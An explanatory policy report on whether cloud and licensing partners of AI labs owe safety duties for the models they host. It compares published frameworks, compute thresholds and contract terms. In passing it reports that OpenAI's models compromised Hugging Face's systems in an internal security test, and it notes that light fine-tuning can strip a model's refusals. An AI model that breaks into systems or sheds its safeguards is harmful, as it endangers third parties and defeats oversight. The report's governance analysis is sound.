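# Safety obligations of cloud and distribution partners that receive an AI lab's models

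## How a lab's model reaches a partner, and what each side then controls

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish policies on how they will test those models for severe risks and what protections they will put in place before release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have such policies. Partners are separate companies that host a lab's models, sell access to them or hold licences to use them in their own products. They include companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose large cloud businesses rent out computers and software over the internet. A lab writes its policy for itself, and outsiders often can't determine whether a partner takes on any matching duty.

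In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of the policy's danger lines until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Suppose tests show that a new model has crossed one of these lines, and Amazon then receives it. Amazon offers the model to its own customers, under its own contracts, from accounts that OpenAI cannot enter. OpenAI's promise covers only OpenAI, which leaves open what Amazon has promised and to whom.

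### Weights, fine-tuning and frameworks

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file, the right software and enough computing power can run the model to get outputs from prompts, which is called inference. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. Labs use fine-tuning to teach a raw model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can use it to weaken those refusals. This is one reason Microsoft checks its cloud customers' fine-tuned models for harmful responses before it allows them to be used.

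Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of a model's weights and are transferred with them. Others are part of the service around the model, including filters that screen prompts and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and the power to close an account. Whoever operates that service controls these safeguards, and a partner that receives the weights does not also receive the lab's monitoring team.

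Under a safety framework, a lab names the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets capability thresholds in advance, and commits to a response when a model reaches one. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, is a simple example. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, outlined it at the time. OpenAI would run tests at least every time its effective training compute (the computation used for training, adjusted for better methods) doubled. It would score each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, in persuasion, in autonomy, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a model still scored High with its safeguards on, OpenAI would not deploy it until better safeguards brought the score down to Medium. If it still scored Critical, OpenAI would stop development until the score fell. If a model scored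 High before safeguards, OpenAI would also tighten security to prevent theft of the weights.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* treats this document and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the same type of document, and considers that type worth encouraging.

### Hosting, managed service and licence

In hosting, the lab rents the partner's machines and runs the model itself. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS, for example, sign in and pay through an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but Anthropic operates the system that runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic also sets the usage limits and processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS handles billing and identity data. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. However, Anthropic may run the model outside AWS for customer workspaces created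 before 18 September 2026.

A managed service reverses most of this. On 8 September 2026, Amazon (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on general sale through Amazon Bedrock, its service that offers many companies' models, and told customers that they need not share any data with OpenAI. AWS's *Data protection* describes a "Model Deployment Account" for each lab in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After the lab delivers its model, AWS puts a full copy of the lab's software for running and training it into that account. The lab has no access to the account, so it cannot see the logs or what customers type.

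Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, its own cloud. It hosts the models, filters prompts and outputs in real time, and has its own authorised employees review flagged material when needed. The models on Azure do not interact with any service that OpenAI runs.

A licence goes further, because it lets the partner build the model into its own products. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2025) had earlier cited its assistant, Copilot, as an example of where it uses those rights. The October 2025 terms also allowed for Microsoft using OpenAI's intellectual property to develop artificial general intelligence, within limits on computing power that OpenAI said were well above the scale of leading models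 at the time.

Apple may have an even looser arrangement. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can fine-tune it or use it to produce smaller models. These details come from one outlet's reporting, not published terms. If the report is right, Apple can make new models from Gemini that Google may never have tested.

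The company that sells a model does not always run it. Customers can buy Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models, and pay for it on their Azure bill. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models there, but it confirms that Anthropic operates the inference for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic reviews the material that its safety systems flag. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure's machines. The Fable and Mythos models, which include Anthropic's most capable, run on Anthropic's infrastructure even when customers buy them through Microsoft. However, Anthropic lets AWS run Fable models on Bedrock. Anthropic has therefore accepted different divisions of control for the same family of models, depending on the partner and the product.

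### Who controls what

The table below gives one example of each route. "Not public" marks points not specified in the companies' announcements and product pages, and "presumably" marks points we inferred from who operates the product.

| | Hosting: Claude Platform on AWS | Managed service: labs' models on Amazon Bedrock | Licence: Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Anthropic runs them on AWS machines; how well they are shielded from AWS is a separate security question | AWS, in accounts the lab cannot enter | Microsoft has rights to the models; which copies it holds, and how early, is not public |
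| Who can alter the model | Anthropic | Customers can fine-tune some models through the service; any right of AWS to alter them for itself is not public | Microsoft, presumably; most of the limits are not public |
| Who runs the filters | Anthropic, presumably | AWS; how much of the filtering the lab designed is not public | Microsoft, presumably; any part OpenAI plays is not public |
| Who sees the logs | Anthropic; AWS gets billing and identity data | AWS; the lab does not | Microsoft, presumably; what it passes to OpenAI is not public |
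| Who decides on launch | Anthropic, typically on the same day as its own service | The lab decides whether to deliver, presumably; AWS sets the schedule for features; any later veto for the lab is not public | Microsoft, presumably, for its own products; how far OpenAI can object is not public |
| Who can cut off a customer | Anthropic, presumably, under its usage policy; AWS controls the account used to sign in | AWS; whether the lab can insist on it is not public | Microsoft, presumably; whether OpenAI can insist on it is not public |

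On Bedrock, a lab hands nearly all operational control of its model to AWS. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lets AWS suspend a customer's access to any model or to Bedrock itself. But a lab can still set conditions before it delivers a model. Anthropic requires human review of use as a condition of access to its Fable models, and under AWS's *Data retention* rules, AWS carries out that review. Customers who refuse to let AWS keep and review their prompts generally can't use those models on Bedrock, though AWS makes exceptions for some approved customers.

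These conditions also change quickly. In June 2026, under an earlier version of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS shared customers' prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. By November that sharing had ended, and Anthropic could no longer see what customers were doing, although the model and the route were the same. The table therefore describes late 2026, and the log row in particular could change by next summer.

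### A promise by one side

A lab writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, as OpenAI did in April 2025. An internal group advises on how to apply it. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Because no partner signs the framework, it does not bind partners. Any safety duty a partner has must come from a contract with the lab, the partner's own framework, or a statute.

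If delivering a model to Amazon counts as deploying it, then the lab's promise already covers the handover, and the lab must be satisfied with the safeguards on the other side before it delivers anything. This depends on how the framework defines "deploy". Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI preparedness framework* that the 2023 version defined it as covering ways of releasing a technology "for external impact", and he couldn't tell how that applied to sharing models with Microsoft. Even a broad definition binds the lab only at the moment of delivery. If a partner later loosens a filter or fine-tunes the model, the lab has no power to stop it unless a contract gives it that power.

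People who worry about this gap tend to run three different complaints together:

- **The partner is not bound.** It has made no relevant promise, or its promise covers only first-party models, the ones it developed itself. The partner may still behave well. It just hasn't undertaken to.
- **The partner is bound to a weaker standard.** It has a framework or a contractual duty that covers the lab's model, but with a higher danger threshold, say, or less monitoring than the lab applies to its own customers.
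- **Nobody outside can tell.** A duty may exist, perhaps a strict one, in a contract that neither company has published.

Secret terms and missing terms call for different remedies. Disclosure might be enough where good terms exist in private, but it would not help where a partner has no safety duties to reveal. Secrecy also gets worse as the chain gets longer. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that the new version revealed little about OpenAI's own security, and asked for outside audits or at least the results of attempted break-ins. An outsider judging a model on Azure or Bedrock needs the same information about the cloud provider too.

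### An early statement of the worry

Stein-Perlman was also among the first to state the problem plainly. In a remark added to his 2023 post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, he wrote that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, and Microsoft can deploy them, "even a great PF [preparedness framework] wouldn't stop dangerous models from being deployed."

He argued the case more fully elsewhere. He tentatively thought that OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft until it built a system that could outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and that a much less capable model could already cause a catastrophe. He also thought Microsoft was worse on safety than OpenAI. If he was right on both points, OpenAI's caution might make little difference, because Microsoft would decide whether an unsafe model was released.

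He later qualified this, concluding that Microsoft probably did not have full, real-time access to OpenAI's work, because its Bing chatbot had launched without the safety-tuned version of GPT-4 that OpenAI already had. He added that the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, though he found it unclear how the board worked. He also cited press reports that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's products only once they launched, but in practice often saw them much earlier.

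In the replies, one reader thought nothing would stop Microsoft from taking a raw model and fine-tuning it less carefully than OpenAI would. Another first took the Bing episode to mean that Microsoft had deliberately removed OpenAI's safety training, but later accepted that Microsoft had more likely received an earlier version of the model and tuned it separately. A third asked who had ever denied that Microsoft's safety practices mattered as much as OpenAI's. Stein-Perlman knew of no one who had, but his complaint was that attention went overwhelmingly to OpenAI.

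Most of this was outsiders guessing at a contract from press reports and a chatbot's behaviour, and the contract has changed more than once since. The central conditional claim still seems right. It assumes that the lab must share its models and that the partner may deploy them without the lab's agreement, and both depend on the contract's terms. His corrections also matter. At first nothing seemed to bind the partner, but after discovering the joint board, he thought the partner might be bound in ways he couldn't check.

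### What the evidence can settle

A company's framework text is good evidence of what it has publicly undertaken and whether it mentions other developers' models, but weak evidence of what its staff do. Contracts could settle whether a partner owes the lab anything, but the public often sees only an announcement the two companies wrote for investors and customers. A recorded case, such as a partner launching against a lab's advice, proves that the failure can happen, though it reveals very little about how often it does. Product documentation is the best source on who operates what today, although it can change within months. Sellers write it to reassure buyers about privacy, so it covers who cannot see a customer's prompts in much more detail than who monitors for misuse. Public statements can establish which protections a company claims for the model weights, but testing those protections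 requires access that outsiders rarely get. Statutes are the firmest source on who owes a duty to the state, and much of their effect on partners depends on whether the law treats a company that hosts or fine-tunes someone else's model as a developer.

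## What the published safety frameworks say about partners

None of the current frameworks from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic has a clear rule for a model that one company builds and another sells. Each contains a few relevant phrases, but the companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

The latest version of Microsoft's framework is from February 2026. Anthropic's is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and its policy page, updated on 2 December, lists nothing newer (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, OpenAI said that during an internal security test its models had recently compromised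 the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also said there was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach Critical, the framework's top level, in cybersecurity.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, the company's first at this level. Amazon put the model on general sale through Bedrock a week later. It therefore now matters in practice what OpenAI's framework requires when a partner sells a dangerous model.

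### Does a partner's release count as OpenAI's deployment?

OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risk. These deployments include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes its earlier reports no longer applicable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

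Unlike the 2023 version, the main text of OpenAI's framework does not define deployment, so readers have to infer how the term applies to partners from the examples and from how OpenAI uses it.

If releasing weights to the public changes the deployment conditions, delivering them to Amazon arguably does too, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's safeguards reports must also cover the ways severe harm could occur in "the given deployment" and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, but monitoring by its own staff would not carry over to Bedrock, so an adequate report would have to describe Amazon's monitoring.

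The opposing argument is mostly about wording. OpenAI writes about models that "we" deploy, and when Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into Copilot under its licence, Microsoft seems to be the one deploying it. OpenAI also uses the word this way in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on cybersecurity. There, OpenAI asks governments to place security duties on developers, on "inference providers" that host and run models, and on "deployers", meaning organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users. By that definition, Amazon is a deployer of Astra. But a policy paper doesn't determine what the word means in a separate framework, and two companies can deploy the same model.

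For a managed service, the better reading of the framework seems to be that the handover counts as OpenAI's deployment, since OpenAI chooses whether to deliver the model. That reading is weaker for a licence, because if the partner already has a right to the model, OpenAI may have no decision to make that the framework could apply to.

When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from "non-OpenAI deployments" of models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI almost certainly meant deployments by rival labs, but the phrase literally covers Microsoft's release of an OpenAI model too. On that reading, the group would count the partner's release as part of the baseline risk when it should be reviewing it, and would rely on public evidence about a company that OpenAI could ask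 directly.

OpenAI's rule on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, has the same problem. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements, provided the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Microsoft is also a frontier developer, so if it released an OpenAI model with weak filters, OpenAI could in principle cite that release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI surely didn't intend this absurd result, and one sentence excluding its own models would rule it out.

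OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a much lower threshold for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. The harms it addresses include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

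The newer framework covers models that "OpenAI has deployed externally", plus some internal use. This wording applies to a model regardless of which company serves it, so once OpenAI has released a model in ChatGPT, the copies on Azure and Bedrock are arguably covered too. OpenAI also commits to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, which is the closest the document comes to mentioning partners. The "deployed externally" wording would be harder to apply to a model that a partner released before OpenAI did, or to a version that Microsoft had altered and offered only in its own products.

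OpenAI makes two of its own companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC for the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European rules. Under the European rules, OpenAI must update its report on a model if its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One of its examples is a change in "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems". The examples don't include a risky integration into Microsoft's systems, although a change in "use" might cover one, and a serious incident is listed separately.

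### What Microsoft's framework covers

Microsoft can be on either side of this relationship, since it sells other labs' models and also builds its own. Under the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft ran an initial screen, called a leading indicator assessment, on models that might have dangerous abilities. The screen used general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that showed frontier capabilities then went through a deeper assessment of specific dangers.

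In 2025 Microsoft screened models that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", any others that it expected might have those capabilities, and any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. These conditions applied regardless of who had built the model, so a new OpenAI flagship could have qualified for screening through its expected capabilities or its training compute.

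However, Microsoft's copy of a model that OpenAI had already released might pass the screen without reaching the deeper assessment. Frontier capabilities meant a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one area, or better-than-frontier performance in most areas. OpenAI's released model was already part of that frontier, so an identical copy could not be ahead of it.

Microsoft replaced these conditions a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026. It now screens any model covered by frontier-model requirements in laws such as the EU AI Act and the newer California and New York statutes. It also screens first- and third-party models that it substantially fine-tunes, which means using more than a third as much compute as the base model. The new framework drops the 10²⁶ threshold and the definition of frontier capabilities. In its change log, Microsoft describes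 the new scope as an alignment with regulation.

On a broad reading, "any model" in scope of those laws includes an OpenAI model that Microsoft only sells. The sentence has no exception for third-party models, and a new OpenAI flagship is the kind of model those laws address. Microsoft would therefore have to screen it before offering it on Azure.

On a narrow reading, the framework covers only models that Microsoft develops and outside models that it has tuned heavily. Microsoft supports this reading when it discusses loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks added in 2026. In both discussions, it says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The fine-tuning rule also makes more sense on this reading, because Microsoft would have little reason to write a special rule for heavily tuned OpenAI flagships if all OpenAI flagships were already in scope.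 Microsoft also runs the screen both during and after pre-training, and running it during pre-training would be hard if another company were training the model.

Microsoft probably meant the narrow reading. The broad reading has some support, because the "first party" remarks concern two risks that Microsoft is still studying, and a heavily tuned model might need a fresh screen. But Microsoft already has a separate rule for repeating the deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning. If the narrow reading is right, the 2026 revision dropped some coverage of outside models that the 2025 wording had allowed for and added a clear rule about one kind of outside model.

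Microsoft can answer the complaint that this leaves out much of what it sells by pointing to its wider AI governance programme, which applies to all models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft". The more natural reading of that phrase includes OpenAI's models on Azure, though a strict reading could limit it to models that Microsoft both develops and deploys.

This is a fair reply, but Microsoft describes the wider programme's duties here much more vaguely than the framework's. Under the framework itself, Microsoft must rate a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. It must bring a high or critical rating down to low or medium before deployment, and pause development and deployment if it can't. Executive officers or their delegates approve the release, and Microsoft publishes information about the model's rating. Under the wider programme, Microsoft promises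 "relevant evaluation" and enough mitigation to bring risk to "an appropriate level". A customer could therefore know that Microsoft had evaluated an OpenAI model without knowing what result would have stopped the sale.

### The one-third rule

The fine-tuning rule is the only part of Microsoft's framework that expressly covers third-party models. The screen applies when Microsoft's fine-tuning takes more than a third as many operations as training the base model did. Labs rarely publish the number of training operations. When Microsoft doesn't know it for a third-party model, it assumes 10²⁵, which puts the threshold for fine-tuning at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

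| Compute used to train the base model | Fine-tuning above which Microsoft runs the screen |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Unknown (third-party model) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

For large models, the default is far stricter than the main rule. If a lab used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and Microsoft knows this, Microsoft can use up to 10²⁶ operations on fine-tuning before the rule applies. If Microsoft doesn't know, the threshold is 30 times lower, at about 1% of the original training compute. Microsoft therefore has a heavier duty towards models it knows less about, which is sensible. But the strict default may not help much with OpenAI's models, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing for years and may well know the figures.

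Even the default is a long way above ordinary fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Take a model with 200 billion weights and a fairly generous set of examples containing 100 million tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The default threshold is nearly 28,000 times that amount. To reach it, Microsoft would need to train this model on about 2.8 trillion tokens, which is closer to pre-training than to typical fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, can use much more compute than training on fixed examples. A serious effort to use it to make someone else's model better at science or hacking might exceed the threshold.

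Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much new ability a company might have added, but a poor one for whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, because weakening refusals can take very little training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledges that users could probably bypass or remove safeguards easily through fine-tuning, and that a model might be unable to pass the company's tests against misuse if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. A partner that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while training it to write better emails would stay far below Microsoft's compute threshold.

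The rule also applies only when Microsoft does the tuning, so it leaves out customers who tune models on Azure. Microsoft doesn't specify whether compute from separate rounds of tuning is counted together. Four rounds at 10% of the base model's compute would total 40%, which exceeds the one-third threshold only if they are.

### Anthropic's missing clause

Of the three companies, Anthropic used to have the clearest rule on partners. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. Before deploying such a model, Anthropic had to show that it had mapped the likely routes to misuse and built several layers of defence. It also had to test those defences against realistic attackers, monitor the system, and be able to fix failures quickly.

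The last item on the list, "Third-party environments", required Anthropic to document how its models would meet all of these criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. The security standard, which covered theft of the model weights except by some kinds of insider, included an identical item.

Like the rest of the policy, these clauses bound only Anthropic, and the public would see only a summary of the resulting report. But Anthropic could not satisfy the standard by pointing to the protections in its own app and ignoring Bedrock. If it couldn't make the required case, it had to put equivalent interim measures in place or restrict deployment.

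Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no such clause in its main text or either appendix, and the changelog doesn't record a removal. Anthropic most likely removed the clauses in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). Later changelog entries list smaller changes, none of which concerns partners.

Anthropic's explanation for the rewrite had little to do with cloud companies. Anthropic argued that no single lab can control the total risk from AI, and that a lab which paused alone might leave less careful developers to set the pace. It had also come to see fixed lists of required controls as too rigid for future models. The clauses on partners were items on such a list, so they may have been dropped with it without anyone deciding that partners mattered less.

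Under the current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, reviews major contracts, "e.g., deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. This review doesn't replace the old clause, because the officer had the same job under version 2.2. The job has probably become less demanding, since the officer could previously check a contract against an explicit requirement about partners' environments. The officer now has broader statements to check against, such as Anthropic's plan to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. A conscientious officer would presumably apply that plan to Bedrock too, but this isn't explicit in the policy, and the public would not learn of a decision not to apply it.

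Some of the detail may now appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover all its publicly deployed models, which ought to include those on partners' platforms, and the protections on each. Anthropic must either keep to the practices it describes or report noteworthy changes. For example, if a Risk Report had listed Anthropic's access to customers' prompts on Bedrock as a protection for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to report the change when that access ended later in 2026.

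Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to honour "contractual obligations with third parties", which could well include the terms of a cloud partnership. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also argues that misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use within Anthropic. If that is right, partners matter less for this kind of risk. They matter much more when a customer tries to make a weapon, because on Bedrock Amazon would have to notice the attempt.

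In their 2025 frameworks, Amazon and Google wrote about the frontier models they develop themselves. Neither company committed to testing Claude against its own danger thresholds before selling it. Later revisions could change that. Both companies also have usage policies for the models they sell, but these limit what customers may do and don't commit either company to withholding a model that is too dangerous.

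### Comparing the thresholds

A partner that applied its own framework to a lab's model would still have to translate the lab's findings into its own categories, and the labels are misleading. The table compares the thresholds for a model that helps people with less expertise make known weapons.

| | Who gets help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
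| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a science or engineering education | Developing and delivering a known threat | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled people | Developing and delivering a known threat | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline given for this threshold |

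OpenAI's High probably matches Microsoft's High most closely. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background, and so is closer to Microsoft's medium-skilled person with a science education than to the "low-skilled" person in Microsoft's Critical, despite the similar terms. Critical would fit if the model also greatly helped people with no training at all. OpenAI's newer framework describes novices the same way for Tier 2, so Tier 2 also probably matches Microsoft's High.

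Microsoft requires further review and mitigation before it releases a model rated High or Critical, and in both cases it has to reduce the risk to medium or lower. The two ratings differ mainly in the security they require. Microsoft aims to protect High models from most cybercrime groups and insider threats, while Critical models get its strongest protections, some of which it has yet to develop.

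The baselines could make a bigger difference. OpenAI compares a model's usefulness with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Microsoft also considers how much the model adds to what people can already get, including models with downloadable weights. As those alternatives improve, the same OpenAI model adds less. OpenAI could honestly rate a model High because it is far more useful than anything from 2021, while Microsoft could honestly rate it Medium because a free model is nearly as good. Microsoft commits only to "consider" current tools, so this outcome isn't certain, but it becomes more likely each year.

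In cybersecurity, the labels may differ in the other direction. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities. Some models that OpenAI rates High would probably be Critical at Microsoft, and Astra almost certainly would be.

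Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. Microsoft, by contrast, may go ahead with a Critical model once its mitigations bring the rating down to medium or low.

### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and tests showed that it gives people with basic laboratory training enough help to make a known biological weapon.

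OpenAI's staff put a model's test results into a capabilities report, and the Safety Advisory Group determines whether the model has reached High capability. If it has, OpenAI needs security controls that meet its High standard, and safeguards against misuse before any external deployment. The group reviews a safeguards report and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. If delivering the model to Microsoft counts as a deployment, the safeguards report should cover Azure's filters and monitoring. If delivery doesn't count, OpenAI could complete the whole process for ChatGPT alone and still deliver the model to Microsoft.

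Microsoft's duties depend on how much it changes the model and on which reading of its framework is right.

| What Microsoft does | Fine-tuning compute | Share of original training | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the model unchanged | None | 0% | Only the wider governance programme applies | Microsoft screens the model, and assesses it more deeply if it shows frontier capabilities |
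| Tunes it lightly for an office assistant | 10²³ | 0.03% | Only the wider governance programme applies | As above, with another deep assessment if the tuning might affect dangerous abilities |
| Tunes it at length for scientific work | 10²⁵ | 3% | Microsoft screens the model only if it doesn't know the original training compute | As above |
| Retrains it heavily | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 40% | Microsoft screens the model, and assesses it more deeply if it shows frontier capabilities | As above |

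If the model reaches the deeper assessment, Microsoft should find that it can help someone with a science education make a known weapon, and rate it High, unless existing tools already offer much the same help. Microsoft would then encrypt the weights and restrict access to them, have security testers try to steal them, and add protections such as refusals and abuse monitoring. It would test the model again and release it only if the rating had fallen to Medium or Low.

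On the narrow reading, none of this is required for a model that Microsoft sells unchanged or tunes lightly, and those are probably the most common cases. Light tuning is the bigger worry because it may remove some of the refusals that OpenAI trained and tested, which an unchanged model keeps. Tuning with 10²³ operations is more than enough to remove some of them.

OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly cover the lightly tuned version either. Enabling fine-tuning can count as a change in deployment conditions, so OpenAI might have to reassess the model when it first allows a partner to tune it. After that, OpenAI has no stated duty to check each version the partner makes. Its guidance on tuned models applies only to those OpenAI tunes itself, and only where the original was below High.

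The heavily tuned model gets the most attention, even though it is where Microsoft has come closest to building its own. This focus is reasonable for finding out who has created a new frontier model, but it does much less to ensure that someone has checked the safeguards on every dangerous model that reaches customers.

These are only the published duties, and actual practice may be better or worse. Microsoft could be testing every OpenAI model it sells against its own weapons thresholds without having promised to. OpenAI might be refusing to deliver a model until it has inspected the partner's filters, and Anthropic's officer might be insisting on ASL-3 protections in every cloud contract. But staff under pressure to launch could also be treating vague duties as optional. Internal safeguards reports and contract reviews would show what the companies actually do, but the companies generally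 keep those private.

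## What the partnership contracts grant and require

Contracts are the most likely place to find a safety duty that binds a partner, because a company can rewrite its own safety framework alone but needs the other side's consent to change a contract. The best-documented example is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 it denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced future systems. In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft could have them "with appropriate safety guardrails", but they did not announce who would decide which guardrails were appropriate.

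### The early exclusion of AGI

OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item on the 2026 trial in *Musk v. Altman*. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in that case, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its founding mission.

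OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and the resulting system would fall outside Microsoft's licences, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*. Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the original aim was to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

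The AGI exclusion was useful as a safety term because it kept AGI out of Microsoft's hands, so nobody had to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. But the exclusion did not cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have stayed within the licence if it was still worse than people at most jobs.

A later test for AGI was even less suited to safety because it measured how much money a system could make, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a report by The Information on the companies' 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

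For models short of AGI, the licence could mean handing over the model itself. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an exhibit in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 for use in Microsoft's own products. Altman stressed that OpenAI remained free to release its own work. He didn't mention any limits on what Microsoft could release, but that omission from a short text to an unhappy former donor is weak evidence that there were none.

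### The guardrails clause

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. The agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Those rights now included models made after AGI, which the companies had previously excluded, on the condition that they came "with appropriate safety guardrails" (OpenAI, 2025).

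The phrase seems to apply only to models made after AGI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, Altman had recently said he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The clause therefore may not have covered Astra, despite the rating. Microsoft may owe OpenAI other safety duties for models like Astra, but the companies did not announce any.

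The companies announced a procedure for declaring AGI, in which OpenAI would make the declaration and an independent expert panel would verify it, but no procedure for deciding whether guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI decides, the clause gives it something close to a veto over Microsoft's most advanced products. If Microsoft decides, the clause adds little to what Microsoft would do anyway. The panel could decide instead, though verifying AGI is the only job the companies announced for it. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board could also decide, but they didn't mention it in the announcement.

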